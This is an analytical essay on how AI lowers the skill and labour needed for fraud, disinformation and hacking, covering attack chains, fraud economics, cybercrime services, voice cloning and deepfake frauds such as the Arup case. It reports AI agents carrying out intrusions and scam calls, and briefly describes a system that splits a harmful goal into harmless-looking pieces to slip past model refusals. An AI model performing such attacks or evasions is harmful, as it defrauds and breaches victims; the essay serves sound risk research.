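# How much human skill AI misuse still requires, and how fast that requirement is falling

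## What must a person know and do to misuse AI?

AI misuse is the deliberate use of an artificial intelligence system to cause harm. The operator, the person misusing the system, might want money from a fraud, votes from a disinformation campaign or files from a company's network. Software can rarely deliver any of these in one step, so the operator has to complete a series of steps. Some require expertise and others only take time, and AI helps much more with some steps than with others.

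In computer security, such a series is usually called an attack chain. A widely used version from the defence company Lockheed Martin divides an intrusion into seven stages, from reconnaissance (studying the target) through the delivery of malicious code to the attacker's final objective, such as stealing data. At Google DeepMind, Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025) used it in *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* to work out where AI would save attackers the most. In *Phase-based Tactical Analysis of Online Operations*, Nimmo and Hutchins (2023) built a ten-stage chain from the operations that Meta's investigators deal with, designed to cover scams and influence campaigns as well as hacking. Their chain starts earlier than most, because an operator needs an internet address, an email account or phone number, and probably a disguise before looking for victims.

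Six steps are enough to compare fraud, disinformation and malware. The operator chooses a target, makes the material or code, delivers it, reacts to what happens, avoids detection, and gets the money or the intended effect. Some operations skip a step, and the order varies. Reacting is easy to overlook, but a whole operation can depend on it. For example, an Iranian hacking group that Meta disrupted in early 2022 posed as job recruiters and delivered malware to a target only after that person had interacted with the attacker in real time.

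Voice fraud demands skill at some of these steps and hardly any at others. Suppose a caller imitates a grandson's voice and tells his grandmother that he needs money tonight. Finding her number and a recording of him takes patience. Imitating his voice used to take a gifted mimic, but cloning software can now do it. The conversation is harder, because she may ask something unexpected or want to ring his mother first, and the caller has to answer at once while still sounding frightened. Collecting the money without being traced by the police depends more on criminal contacts than on technique.

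In a documented disinformation case from 2020, the Internet Research Agency, a Russian "troll farm", ran a news website called PeaceData. It used image-generating software to make faces for the site's invented editors. Nimmo and Hutchins's breakdown of the case shows that people did nearly everything else. They searched job sites and LinkedIn for freelance journalists, recruited writers who did not know whom they were working for, paid them through PayPal, found a professional translator, and posted links in politically sympathetic Facebook groups. When the operation came to light, they denied it in messages to the contributors. Most of this was office work. The scarce skill was writing text that native readers would accept, and the agency paid freelancers to do that.

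Malware requires human skill at a different step. Anthropic (2025), the developer of the Claude models, described a criminal who used Claude to build ransomware, software that locks a victim's files so that an attacker can demand payment. The criminal offered the packages on internet forums for $400 to $1,200. Anthropic judged that the criminal could not have written or repaired the core components, such as the encryption, without the model. AI therefore supplied the expertise to build the ransomware, and advertising it took only time, but the buyers still had to get it into a victim's network and collect a ransom.

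### Skill, labour and practice

These cases place two demands on the operator, skill and labour. The skill requirement is the minimum knowledge and ability a person needs to carry out a harmful task. The labour requirement is the human working time the task takes, whatever the person's skill. Writing to a thousand strangers by hand takes little skill but a lot of labour. Discovering a zero-day vulnerability, a software flaw that the maker does not yet know about, takes a lot of both. Rodriguez and colleagues note that it can require months of expert research.

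When misuse takes less labour, existing operators can do more, and when it takes less skill, new people can take part. Rodriguez and colleagues at DeepMind make a similar distinction between "throughput uplift", an increase in the speed and scale of attacks, and "capability uplift", an improvement in skills that lets more people launch sophisticated attacks. The two need not increase together. In early 2025 the group tested Gemini 2.0 Flash on 50 capture-the-flag challenges, hacking exercises in which the solver must retrieve a hidden piece of text from a deliberately vulnerable system. The model solved 11, and the group concluded that the AI of the time mainly made attackers faster and let them work at larger scale.

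North Korea's remote workers are evidence for the other side. For years the regime has placed people under false identities in technology jobs abroad to earn money in defiance of sanctions. According to Anthropic, these workers used to need years of specialised training, so the regime's capacity to train them limited the scheme. By August 2025 the company was finding users who could not write basic code or communicate professionally in English, yet passed technical interviews with Claude's help and kept the jobs. Someone still had to work every day, so most of the labour remained. The evidence is Anthropic's interpretation of its own users' activity, and it cannot show how the same people would have managed with other help.

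Some parts of a skill are also harder to pass on than others. Economists distinguish codifiable knowledge, which fits into a manual or database, from tacit knowledge, the judgement and dexterity that people struggle to put into words. *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (2025), which takes the distinction from the philosopher Michael Polanyi, adds that people usually need tacit knowledge to interpret written instructions and adapt them to real conditions. They acquire it by doing the work, often beside someone more experienced. If this is right, a novice with perfect instructions may still be unable to carry them out.

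In June 2023, for the Atlantic Council think tank's study *Hacking with AI*, Hamin and Scott (2024) had people with different amounts of technical experience play cyber war games using either ChatGPT or search engines and existing online resources. The chatbot helped novices produce working code and commands more quickly, but it also gave false answers that they were badly placed to spot. The trial only illustrates this problem, because it was too small to measure it (Hamin and Scott thank four participants by name). Models have since become far more accurate, but people still learn to recognize wrong answers through practice.

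### Advice, finished material and action

How much of this matters depends on how AI stands in for the operator, which it can do in three ways. It can advise, but the person must then know what to ask, understand the answer and act on it. It can produce finished material, such as a photograph, a letter or a program, so that the person only has to judge whether it is good enough and use it. Or it can carry out the steps itself, for example by running a command, reading the result and using it to choose the next command. The person then supplies a goal, money and access, and perhaps checks the outcome, while the software does much of the trial and error through which a human would have gained tacit knowledge.

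Before late 2022, operators mostly had specialist generators that each made one kind of material. The faces on PeaceData came from a generative adversarial network, a pair of neural networks in which one produces images and the other is trained to distinguish them from real photographs. Nimmo and Hutchins found such faces on the fake accounts of many operations and noted that free websites supplied them. Using these websites took no skill, but they only provided profile pictures.

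ChatGPT's release in November 2022 put advice and finished text into a single general-purpose product. *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (Hughes, Collier and Thomas, 2026) reports that programmers at first used chatbots in place of cheat sheets and question-and-answer sites, asking about a specific problem and pasting the answer into their own program. They still had to run the code and work out why it failed. That limit persisted with much better models. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomised trial for the research institute RAND with 157 participants, half of whom had AI tools. Novices gained most on the first questions of each attack chain, which the researchers call an "onboarding" effect, and almost nobody finished the harder chains with or without AI.

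Coding agents, which came into wide use in 2025, allowed AI to carry out tasks as well as advise on them. An agent is a language model connected to tools. Hughes and colleagues explain that developers train the model to write requests in a fixed form, for instance to read or change a file. The software around the model, called scaffolding, detects each request, performs it and returns the result to the model. This process repeats, so the model can work through a task without a person copying anything between it and the tools. In August 2025 Anthropic reported that criminals were using AI to perform sophisticated attacks as well as to get advice on them. One had used Claude Code, the company's coding agent, in a data-theft and extortion campaign against at least 17 organisations.

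*AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) reports what happened when a RAND team gave an agent the tasks from its earlier human trial. Claude Code, using models available in April 2026, solved every challenge in under an hour each, for less than $20 in total. The prompts contained no meaningful security knowledge, and the human mainly dealt with processes that had hung. Much of the difficulty for people using chatbots had therefore been turning advice into action. But the models had also improved since the human trial, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the tools. Nobody was defending the target systems either, an omission the RAND team says future tests must correct.

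In 2026 AI agents began to complete much longer operations. In February the International AI Safety Report, an expert assessment covered by the news site TechInformed, stated that AI could assist at many steps of an attack but could not reliably carry out a long sequence without people. Agents lost track of what they had done and failed to recover from simple errors. By May that judgement needed revising. In a test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed all 32 steps of a simulated intrusion into a corporate network in 2 of 10 attempts, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. Anthropic's Mythos Preview had already completed the simulation. Two in ten is still a poor success rate for an attacker whose failed attempts might raise the alarm, and neither model had completed a second simulation, of an industrial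 control system.

Real operations show the same change. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers cases from December 2025 to August 2026. In most of the cyber operations it describes, AI directly carried out or coordinated the attack, while people set the targets and reviewed the stolen data. Anthropic concludes that AI has "collapsed the labor and tooling gap" between well-resourced state operations and individuals. It also cautions that it chose the most notable and novel cases, so we cannot infer from them what a typical misuser does.

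### What an operator could already download or hire

The skill needed for hacking had been falling for decades before AI. Hughes and colleagues describe hacking in the 1980s and early 1990s as an individual craft. A small number of fairly skilled people built their own tools, swapped ideas on bulletin boards and broke into corporate and government networks, often with surprising success. As the web drew in more people during the 1990s, newcomers started out by running tools that others had written, with little understanding of how they worked. More experienced hackers called these newcomers script kiddies, or "skids".

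The tools were hard to use, so people also began selling help with configuring them. Sellers eventually found it more profitable to keep the tool and sell access to it, together with the support. This model, called cybercrime-as-a-service, split crimes into separate lines of business from the 2000s. One group would specialise in breaking into systems and selling the access, while another rented out a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. The Blackhole exploit kit, which attacked visitors' computers through weaknesses in their software, was available to lease from 2010 until its owner's arrest in 2013. *Malware and Exploits on the Dark Web* (2022) cites an estimate that it was behind more than half of web threats in 2012.

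*Cybercrime is (often) boring*, a study by Collier, Clayton and colleagues from before the chatbot era, drew on interviews and underground forums. It reports that customers of such services "require no technical skill whatsoever". The work had moved to the suppliers, who spent their days on customer queries, bug fixes and server maintenance, and many of them burned out. A later summary of this research, Light Blue Touchpaper's *Cybercrime is (still) (often) boring*, describes a skill barrier reduced "to near zero".

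That phrase fits buying a single attack better than it fits carrying out a whole profitable crime. Collier and colleagues themselves note that a buyer of exploit kits had to find an honest seller in communities full of swindlers, pay an often high price, make the product work, and turn the results into cash. *Entanglement* (2022) cites two studies, one of eight anonymous markets over six years and one of a large hacking forum over eleven, that both found only a limited number of specialised services on offer. One possible reason is that many of the tasks need computing expertise but no secrecy, so a criminal can hire an ordinary freelancer who need not know the purpose. PeaceData found its writers in much this way.

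Uplift is the difference AI access makes to what a person can achieve, compared with the same person using other resources. Nobody can observe one person both with and without AI on the same first attempt, so researchers compare groups. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies*, define a human uplift study as one that measures how access to an AI system affects performance on a task relative to a control group. They call the term something of a misnomer because some of these studies find no improvement. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), who tested novices on biology tasks, take uplift to mean doing better than with internet-only resources. Anthropic uses the word more loosely, for how much AI adds to the speed, scale and depth of the operations it detects, which have no control group.

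How much AI appears to help a novice can depend on the comparison. A novice who gets an AI to build a tool for knocking websites offline has gained a lot over a novice with a search engine, but almost nothing over one who pays a "booter" service to do it. Trials with an internet-only control group leave out the novice who pays. Paskov and colleagues point out that the control group is also getting harder to define, because so many everyday tools now include AI. On the forums that Hughes and colleagues studied, low-skilled users mostly found little use for AI coding tools when ready-made scripts were already available.

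## Why would less skill or labour mean more harm?

We might expect more harm when a harmful task takes less skill or labour, but how much more depends on what else limits attackers. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) estimates the yearly damage from a type of cyberattack by multiplying four factors: the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the probability that an attempt succeeds, and the damage from each success. Lowering the skill requirement mainly increases the number of attackers, while lowering the labour requirement mainly increases the attempts each one makes.

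The group built nine such models, and AI available at the time raised the estimated risk in seven of them. No single factor accounted for most of the increase. Human experts estimated AI's effect for only one model, and language models simulating experts produced the estimates for the rest. The group advises against basing decisions on the exact numbers. The four factors are more useful for checking each step of the argument.

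### More people qualify

Suppose 10,000 people want to carry out a certain attack, and their skill follows a normal distribution (a bell curve). If the attack requires skill two standard deviations above their average, 2.3% of them, or about 230 people, can carry it out. If AI lowers the requirement to one standard deviation above average, 15.9% can, or about 1,590 people, which is about seven times as many.

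The effect of lowering the required skill by one standard deviation depends on where the requirement starts. Lowering it from three standard deviations above average to two multiplies the number of people who qualify by about 17, while lowering it from one to the average only triples that number. AI could therefore cause the largest proportional increase in capable people for attacks that very few can manage, although easier attacks would gain the most people in absolute terms.

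Seven times as many attackers may do less than seven times as much damage, because people who only just meet the skill threshold will probably fail more often and pick worse targets. The threshold model leaves this out because it treats skill as pass or fail. If each newcomer in the example did a tenth as much damage as one of the original attackers, the total would rise by about 60%. The example also assumes that skill follows a bell curve, but real hacking skill may be spread much less evenly.

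### More targets pay

Cheaper attempts can increase harm even if nobody new takes up crime. In *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?*, Microsoft researcher Herley (2012) calls a target viable if attacking it is profitable. Let *d* be the viable share of the population, *G* the net gain from a viable target and *C* the cost of an attempt. Attacking everyone is profitable if *d* × *G* > (1 − *d*) × *C*, or equivalently *d* > *C*/(*G* + *C*). Because *G* is the gain after subtracting *C*, *G* + *C* is the gross gain. An attempt is therefore profitable on average when the viable share times the gross gain exceeds the cost.

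Suppose a successful fraud brings in $2,000. If each attempt costs $20, the fraudster breaks even when one target in 100 falls for it. If AI cuts the cost to $0.50 per attempt, the fraudster needs only one in 4,000.

Herley used this model to explain why scammers kept sending emails about Nigerian fortunes long after the story had become a joke. On one website that catalogued scam emails, 51% named Nigeria as the source of the money and another 34% named a different West African country. Sending these emails cost almost nothing, but answering the replies took hours of work, which was wasted if the person became suspicious after a week of correspondence. An absurd first email put such people off from the start, so those who did reply were unusually likely to pay. A more believable email would probably have found more victims, but it would also have drawn so many replies from people who never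 paid that the scammer would have earned less.

If a language model handles the correspondence, the scammer can afford to talk to doubters. In another illustrative case, one person in 1,000 is viable and pays $2,000, and the scammer can tell viable people from the rest 90% of the time, an accuracy Herley uses in several examples. When a conversation costs $20, the scammer maximizes profit under Herley's formula by pursuing about 36% of the viable people and 1.5% of everyone else. At $0.50 per conversation, those shares rise to 95% and 44%. The scammer then has 2.7 times as many victims and draws about thirty times as many people into a conversation.

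A few months after ChatGPT's release, Schneier and Raghavan (2023) predicted a change of this kind in *Brace Yourself for a Tidal Wave of ChatGPT Email Scams*. They argued that the work of persuading people limited scams more than the number of first replies did, and that one scammer with a laptop could now run hundreds or thousands of conversations at once. They also expected subtler approaches to catch people who would never believe in a Nigerian prince. In Herley's terms, the viable share would rise as the cost fell. They made this forecast before there was much evidence of how scammers would use the technology.

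Low costs also protect an attacker with little money from a run of bad luck. In one of Herley's examples, each attempt costs $20 and has a one-in-1,000 chance of success. An attacker with $10,000 can make 500 attempts, and has about a 60% chance of running out of money before finding a victim. At $0.50 per attempt, the same money would pay for 20,000 attempts, and the chance of finding no victim would be negligible.

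Many attacks also have a large upfront cost. *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits* (Carlini, Nasr and colleagues, 2025) uses a simple model in which an attack is worth the profit per victim times the number of victims, minus the cost of finding a weakness and developing a way to exploit it. This explains why criminals concentrate on popular software. Attacking a program with 10,000 users is cheaper than attacking one with ten million, but not a thousand times cheaper. If, for illustration, development costs $50,000 and the average user yields $1, only programs with more than 50,000 users are worth attacking. If the development cost falls to $2,000, programs with more than 2,000 users become worth attacking.

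Differences among targets have also protected people, because adapting an attack to each target took human effort. Herley calculated that splitting a pool of viable victims into twenty groups, each requiring a different attack, cuts the share an attacker can profitably pursue from 34% to 2%. Carlini and colleagues expect AI to weaken this protection by tailoring attacks cheaply. As a test, they had language models search half a million emails from the energy company Enron for sensitive information. The models found more than 600 passwords, about twice as many as a conventional scanning tool, and raised fewer false alarms. The search cost $60 to $100, against $1.50 for the conventional tool, so it was worth doing only if each password was worth more than about 40 cents. Carlini and colleagues have technically capable attackers in mind, so AI would save these attackers labour more than skill.

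*The Script Kiddy Bar Has Been Lowered* (Sanabria, 2026) gives cost figures for real attacks by criminals who used Cairn, an open-source program that pursues a goal with the help of AI models. The criminals had left their own installations unsecured, so researchers at the consultancy NorForge could read their instructions, some as crude as "fetch credit cards". The attacks failed about 90% of the time and cost $4.17 per target, or roughly $50 per success. By Herley's rule, each success had to bring in a little over $50 on average to cover the cost of the attacks. Turning stolen card numbers into money takes further work.

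### The work that remains

If AI removes a fraction *p* of the labour in an operation, people still have to do the remaining 1 − *p*. With the same working hours, output can rise to at most 1/(1 − *p*) times its previous level, by the same reasoning as Amdahl's law in computer science. For example, removing 80% of the labour allows at most five times the output.

A fraudster who spends ten hours on each victim, eight exchanging messages and two moving the money, can deal with four victims in a 40-hour week. If AI takes over all the messages, the number rises to twenty, and a faster chatbot would not raise it further. If the messages still need two hours of supervision per victim, the number rises only to ten. Micah Musser's cost model of disinformation campaigns applies similar accounting to propagandists who check a language model's drafts.

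If AI takes over 90% of the labour, the same people can do ten times as much, and if it takes over 99%, they can do a hundred times as much. A model that takes over a small remaining task could therefore make more difference than an earlier model that took over most of the work.

Even the fivefold increase assumes that the fraudster can spend the saved hours on the remaining work, but sometimes the limit is something other than time. Herley's later article, *Security, Cybercrime, and Scale*, describes what happens after a thief steals a bank password. Banks can reverse most transfers, so the thief needs a money mule, who accepts a transfer from the victim's account and sends the money on irreversibly, for example through Western Union. After one or two uses, the mule's transactions start to bounce. Recruiting mules was therefore the bottleneck, and a thief who stole ten times as many passwords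 would have earned hardly any more. Stolen logins sold for a tiny fraction of the account balances. Cryptocurrency has since given criminals another way to take irreversible payments, so this bottleneck may matter less now.

In other operations, human labour is the bottleneck. Russia's cyberattacks played a fairly modest part in its 2022 invasion of Ukraine. *Tipping the Scales* (2025), a report from the Washington think tank CNAS, treats this as evidence that sophisticated cyberattacks are generally hard to coordinate with a military campaign, because they take months of planning and thousands of hours of labour. If AI could do most of that work, a state could attack at short notice and more often.

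### Learning a skill or buying it

A person who lacks a skill can learn it or pay someone who has it, so the effective barrier is the cheaper option. Suppose a beginner would need $4,000 worth of time to learn to carry out a particular attack, while a criminal service sells the same attack for $300. If AI cuts the cost of learning by 90%, to $400, the barrier is still $300. If AI cuts it to $50, the barrier falls by only $250, even though learning costs $3,950 less. AI can make a much larger difference to a task that no criminal service offers.

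Swindlers also raise the real cost of hiring. *The Cybercrime Industry* (Lusthaus, 2025) describes a trade that operates amid "intense levels of distrust". If half the sellers in our example took the $300 and disappeared, a buyer would spend $600 on average to get one working attack, and learning with AI for $400 would be cheaper. A subscription to an ordinary AI product avoids that risk, though the developer may close the account. Sellers can also use AI to cut their own costs, and the prices of AI services made for criminals belong in the same comparison.

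### Why so many targets escape

Long before AI could help, far more attacks were possible than anyone carried out. In *Where Do All the Attacks Go?*, Florêncio and Herley (2011) tried to explain why most internet users seem to get through a year unharmed despite poor security. They argued that a large-scale attack has to be profitable on average, so a few easy victims are not enough. A dog's name may occasionally open someone's bank account, but finding out the names of a million people's dogs would cost far more than the information is worth.

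If, for example, one dog's name in 10,000 gave access to $2,000, each name would be worth 20 cents on average, so nobody would pay a person to look them up. If software could find each name for five cents, the attack might become profitable, depending on the cost of emptying the accounts. Florêncio and Herley's argument is a good reason not to assume that criminals will do everything AI makes possible, but it is less reassuring about what happens as costs fall.

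A new crime can also stop growing for reasons unrelated to skill. *Silicon den* (Anderson, Clayton and colleagues, 2021) compares cybercriminals to technology startup founders and divides the development of a crime into six stages. First, the preconditions must exist, including any infrastructure the crime depends on. Criminals then have to overcome barriers to entry, such as a lack of skill, and find a way to scale up. Bottlenecks may slow them down, and their success depends on defenders being absent or ineffective. Finally, growth levels off as criminals compete for the same limited resources.

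AI that replaces expertise lowers one barrier to entry, but the later obstacles remain. Money is another constraint, because criminals cannot raise venture capital and must fund new projects from their profits. Writing on Light Blue Touchpaper, the researchers compare this to running "a tech startup with the financial infrastructure of an ice-cream stall". AI that makes it cheaper to get started might especially help criminals with so little capital.

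Saturation could offset much of the harm from an increase in attackers, because many would reach the same victims. If there are 1,000 viable victims and each gang reaches a random tenth of them, ten gangs together reach about 650. Seventy gangs reach 999, which is only about one and a half times as many victims for seven times as many gangs. Each gang's average share falls by nearly 80%, and some would presumably give up. Hughes and colleagues found encouraging signs on underground forums that saturation and AI developers' safeguards were limiting new harms. However, the example assumes a fixed pool of victims, and cheaper or more convincing attacks could enlarge it.

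Also, most people who could commit these crimes may not want to. In *Security, Cybercrime, and Scale*, Herley remarks that two million attackers would be equal to about a third of the number of software developers worldwide. That implies there were about six million developers at the time, and presumably most of them never robbed anyone online. Collier and Clayton (2022) argue in *A "sophisticated attack"?* that victims and others have incentives to describe very ordinary cybercrimes as sophisticated. If many attacks never took much skill, lowering the skill requirement further may attract few new people to them.

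But motive and skill may be linked. People with valuable technical skills can usually earn a good legal living, so those most tempted by crime may be the ones who lack the skills for it, and a lower skill requirement would make it possible for them. Easy tools might also appeal to people who would never have spent months learning to hack. Experts disagree widely on how many would take part. In the one model that Murray and colleagues put to human experts, estimates of AI's effect varied much more for quantities, including the number of attackers, than for the probability of success, partly because a probability cannot exceed one.

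Sanabria thinks that a shortage of attackers has been protecting us, because there were more easy targets than criminals could exploit. Sanabria's evidence is the 2016 breach of the ride-hailing company Uber. Two criminals hired a programmer to write a script that tested leaked passwords on GitHub, a site where companies store their code. The script found more than 100,000 working logins. The pair ranked the organisations these would open by the popularity of their websites and began with Uber, at the top. They had used only one other set of logins when the police arrested them, so more than 99.99% remained unused.

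The other logins may have been worth much less, because the criminals had deliberately started with the most promising names and, as Herley's account of bank passwords shows, a working login is not necessarily profitable. Still, even if only one in 1,000 was worth the effort, about 100 more organisations were exposed. The pair had already bought the skill they lacked but still needed time to go through the list, which AI agents able to investigate every login would have supplied.

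## How much skill does voice fraud still take?

A website and a few seconds of a person's recorded speech are now enough to imitate their voice, so AI has almost removed the skill needed for this step of a fraud. It is less clear how much AI has reduced the skill needed for the rest of the call.

Fraudsters have had four main ways to copy a voice with AI. The newer ones have not fully replaced the older ones, because each suits a different kind of fraud.

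| Method | Recorded speech of the target | What the operator has to know | Live conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Custom-trained model, around 2019 | Often hours, with transcripts | How to prepare data and train a neural network on a powerful computer | Hardly possible, since the lines are made in advance |
| Consumer cloning service, from 2023 | Seconds to a few minutes | How to upload a file and type | Awkward, since someone must type each reply |
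| Real-time voice conversion | A short clip, or more for a closer match | How to set up the software and act the part | Yes, with a person speaking |
| Speech agent | A short clip, or none if any voice will do | How to write instructions and connect the agent to a phone line | Yes, with software speaking |

### From hours of speech to seconds

A program that reads text aloud in someone's voice has to pronounce the words correctly and sound like that person. Older custom systems learned to do both from recordings of the same speaker. According to *AI based Presentation Creator With Customized Audio Content Delivery* (2021), this took many hours of transcribed speech, and adding a new voice meant retraining the whole model. A fraudster might have found that much audio of a politician or a chief executive who gave frequent interviews, but rarely of a private person, such as someone's grandson.

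Newer systems learn the two things separately. A neural network called a speaker encoder turns a clip of speech into a fixed-length list of numbers, known as an embedding. Developers train the encoder on recordings of many people, so that two clips of the same person produce similar lists whatever the words, and clips of different people produce dissimilar ones. The usual measure of similarity between two embeddings **a** and **b** is the cosine of the angle between them:

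similarity = (**a** · **b**) / (‖**a**‖ × ‖**b**‖)

The result is 1 if the lists point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. If each voice had only two numbers, (3, 4) and (4, 3) would score 24/25, or 0.96, and (3, 4) and (4, −3) would score 0. Real embeddings usually contain hundreds of numbers.

Two more components produce the speech. A synthesizer takes the text and the embedding and generates a spectrogram, a chart of how much energy the sound has at each frequency over time. A vocoder then converts the spectrogram into audio. In *Zero-Shot Long-Form Voice Cloning with Dynamic Convolution Attention*, Gorodetskii and Ozhiganov (2022) trained the three components independently and could reproduce a new voice from a few seconds of speech. A few seconds are enough because the system has already learned from other people how to pronounce words and how voices vary, so the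 clip only has to show where the new voice lies within that variation. Ten seconds of speech is 3,600 times less than ten hours.

A single embedding leaves out some of what makes a voice recognizable. According to *The NPU-HWC System for the ISCSLP 2024 Inspirational and Convincing Audio Generation* (2024), speech generated from one often doesn't sound enough like the original speaker, so some developers add separate information about rhythm and intonation. Others give the clip itself to a language model trained on speech, which continues in the same voice. One such model, VALL-E, needs a three-second clip. *MiniMax-Speech* (2025) describes a system that also works without a transcript, which saves the user the small task of transcribing the clip.

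Voice cloning came to require less knowledge as well as a shorter voice sample. The presentation software of 2021 combined an encoder and a synthesizer that other researchers had already published, so its developers had to program but did not have to invent anything. Consumer services then let users run the same process by uploading a recording.

### Consent checks in consumer products

A company that sells voice cloning could make misuse harder by checking that the speaker has agreed. For *Do These 6 AI Voice Cloning Companies Do Enough to Prevent Misuse?* (2025), Consumer Reports researchers tried to clone an employee's voice from existing audio, using products from Descript, ElevenLabs, Lovo, PlayHT, Resemble AI and Speechify. Four of the six (ElevenLabs, Speechify, PlayHT and Lovo) only required the user to tick a box, or make a similar declaration, confirming a legal right to the voice,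 according to IT Brew's *Popular AI voice cloning softwares lack proper safeguards against misuse* (2025).

Descript asked for a recording of a consent statement, which the investigators judged easy to get round, and Resemble AI's check was also imperfect. The services were free or cheap. Consumer Reports adds, in its account of its Senate testimony, that many of them did not collect identifying information from customers, so a fraudster who lied about consent ran little risk of being traced.

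The companies may have tightened their checks since March 2025, but even a strict check would only affect people who use that company's service. Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, run on the user's own computer, where no company can ask for consent. Installing them takes more knowledge than using a website, so better checks would raise the skill requirement somewhat, mainly for the least skilled.

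### Can listeners tell?

How good a voice clone has to be depends on the caller's story. A caller who claims to be from the victim's bank only has to sound human, while one who claims to be the victim's grandson has to sound like him. Researchers have tested clones against both standards.

*VIPBench* (Tang and Groh, 2026) is the largest recent test of how closely voice clones resemble the people they copy. In the study, 1,290 listeners heard pairs of recordings of 100 American public figures and their clones, and judged whether both recordings in a pair came from the same person. A commercial service made each clone from one real recording, and the recordings in the study averaged about 12 seconds. Listeners judged a clone and a real recording to be the same person 59% of the time. They did so for two real recordings of the same speaker only 69% of the time, so people often fail to match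 real voices too. They also mistook a different person of the same sex, accent group and age bracket for the speaker 26% of the time.

An untrained impostor with roughly the right background would therefore pass about a quarter of the time, and a cheap clone closes about three quarters of the gap between that impostor's pass rate and the real speaker's. The clone still fails in two judgments out of five. These listeners could name the speaker in only about a fifth of the judgments. A victim who has known the voice for twenty years might notice more, but strong expectations about who is calling could also make them easier to fool.

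Clones were more convincing in an earlier study, *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones* (Barrington, Cooper and Farid, 2025), where participants took a clone for the real speaker about 80% of the time. When asked instead whether a voice was AI-generated, they were right about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. *A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection* (2026) summarises a 2023 experiment with English and Mandarin recordings, in which listeners spotted fakes about 73% of the time and hearing examples beforehand helped only slightly. These studies used different voices and software, so the drop from 73% to 60% is weak evidence of a trend.

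Fraud that doesn't involve imitating a particular person appears to take even less skill. Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues (2026), in *Can You Tell It's AI?*, had 22 people listen to 16 opening lines of scam calls, half spoken by people and half by stock AI voices reading identical scripts. The listeners classified 37.5% correctly, below the 50% expected from guessing. Most of them labelled six of the eight AI clips as human, and five of the eight human clips as AI. A study with 22 listeners and two human speakers is too small to show that AI voices seem more human than people do. Lavan, Irvine and colleagues (2025), in *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic*, looked for that effect, which other researchers had reported for AI-generated faces, and did not find it in voice clones.

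The listeners in all these tests had been told to pay attention to the voice. A victim gets no such warning and has a frightening story to think about. Bhatti and colleagues cite earlier research in which people often went along with scam calls even after expressing suspicion. A clone that fails two times in five in the laboratory could be more than good enough for a fraudster, who can call someone else when it fails.

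### Holding a conversation

A typed script works for a voicemail or a short plea for help, but it fails when the victim asks a question, because typing a reply leaves a silence. Real-time voice conversion avoids that silence by letting the operator speak normally. The software keeps the words and timing but replaces the sound of the voice. *The Age of Sensorial Zero Trust* (2025) describes the basic step as applying a stored set of voice characteristics to another recording instead of to new text.

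The operator then has to act the part, using the right vocabulary, speaking in a believable accent, knowing what the imitated person would know, and improvising. A U.S. Department of Justice prosecution involves a modest case of the same arrangement, with a face instead of a voice. Prosecutors allege that senior staff at the American subsidiary of a telecommunications company hid an employee's departure in 2020 and, until May 2025, had the person's salary paid into an account they controlled. When the head office's personnel department in Malaysia asked for an exit interview, they recruited somebody to impersonate the employee. The personnel department then wanted a video call, so the impostor used an AI program to take on the employee's face. The software changed the impostor's appearance, but the defendants still needed a person willing to sit through the interview and answer as the employee.

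Speech agents can replace that person as well. An agent turns the victim's speech into text, has a language model decide what to say or do, and speaks the answer. For *Voice-Enabled AI Agents can Perform Common Scams* (2024), Fang, Bowman and Kang built agents to carry out common scams from a list collected by the government, and gave them simple tools for operating websites. The agents could complete the actions in real time without help. Overall, they succeeded in about a third of attempts, at an average cost of under a dollar per success.

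The researchers played the victims themselves and acted gullible. The experiment showed that software could get through the steps of a scam, such as taking a security code over the phone and entering it on a website, but it could not show whether real people would hand over the code. The 2024 models it used failed largely because of misheard words and clumsy handling of websites. Speech recognition and website handling have since improved so much that the success rate is now mainly of historical interest.

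Bhatti and colleagues describe two later systems that together cover persuasion and planning, which were mostly assumed in the 2024 test. ViKing, built by Figueiredo and colleagues, connects a language model to speech software and a telephone line, and in controlled experiments it extracted sensitive information from people at substantial rates. Those rates may not carry over to real calls, because participants in an experiment have less to lose than people guarding their savings. Badhe's ScamAgent stores earlier turns of a conversation and splits a harmful goal into pieces that look innocent enough to get past a model's refusals.

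AI voice agents reduce the labour needed for phone fraud more than the skill. Reading a bank-fraud script over the phone never took much training, but each caller could speak to only one person at a time. An agent can make many calls at once, which in Herley's model makes it worthwhile to pursue people who are less likely to fall for the scam.

### What people still did in three large frauds

Criminals were reportedly using cloned voices against companies before consumer voice-cloning services existed. *The Age of Sensorial Zero Trust* cites an energy firm that lost €220,000 in 2019 to a caller imitating a chief executive. Losses in the best-known recent cases are at least a hundred times larger, and those cases show in some detail how people and software divided the work.

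In January 2024 an employee in the Hong Kong office of Arup, a British engineering company, received a message about a secret transaction that seemed to come from the firm's chief financial officer in the UK. The employee suspected phishing at first, but was reassured by a video call with the finance chief and several colleagues, all of them fakes. The employee then made 15 transfers totalling HK$200 million, about $25 million.

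Hong Kong police said the fraudsters had prepared the footage in advance from publicly available recordings. The figures on the screen gave instructions and barely interacted with the employee. The fraudsters had therefore worked around the technology's weakness by staging a meeting in which a junior employee would not expect to say much. AI was essential to the deception, but most of the skill went into staging it. Besides planning the meeting, the fraudsters had to learn who worked with whom, collect the recordings, write the messages before and after the call, and open or obtain the receiving accounts.

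Two years later, fraudsters stole €95 million from Fideuram, the private bank of Italy's Intesa Sanpaolo. According to Reuters' *AI messaging scam costs Italy's top bank Intesa millions, sources say* (2026), the fraud began in February with a WhatsApp message to Fideuram's chairman that appeared to come from Intesa's chief executive and urgently requested help with an overseas transaction. A caller using the cloned voice of a senior partner at a prominent law firm then confirmed the request. The chairman told his finance department to arrange the transfers, mainly to accounts in China and Hong Kong. Authorities later recovered about €53 million.

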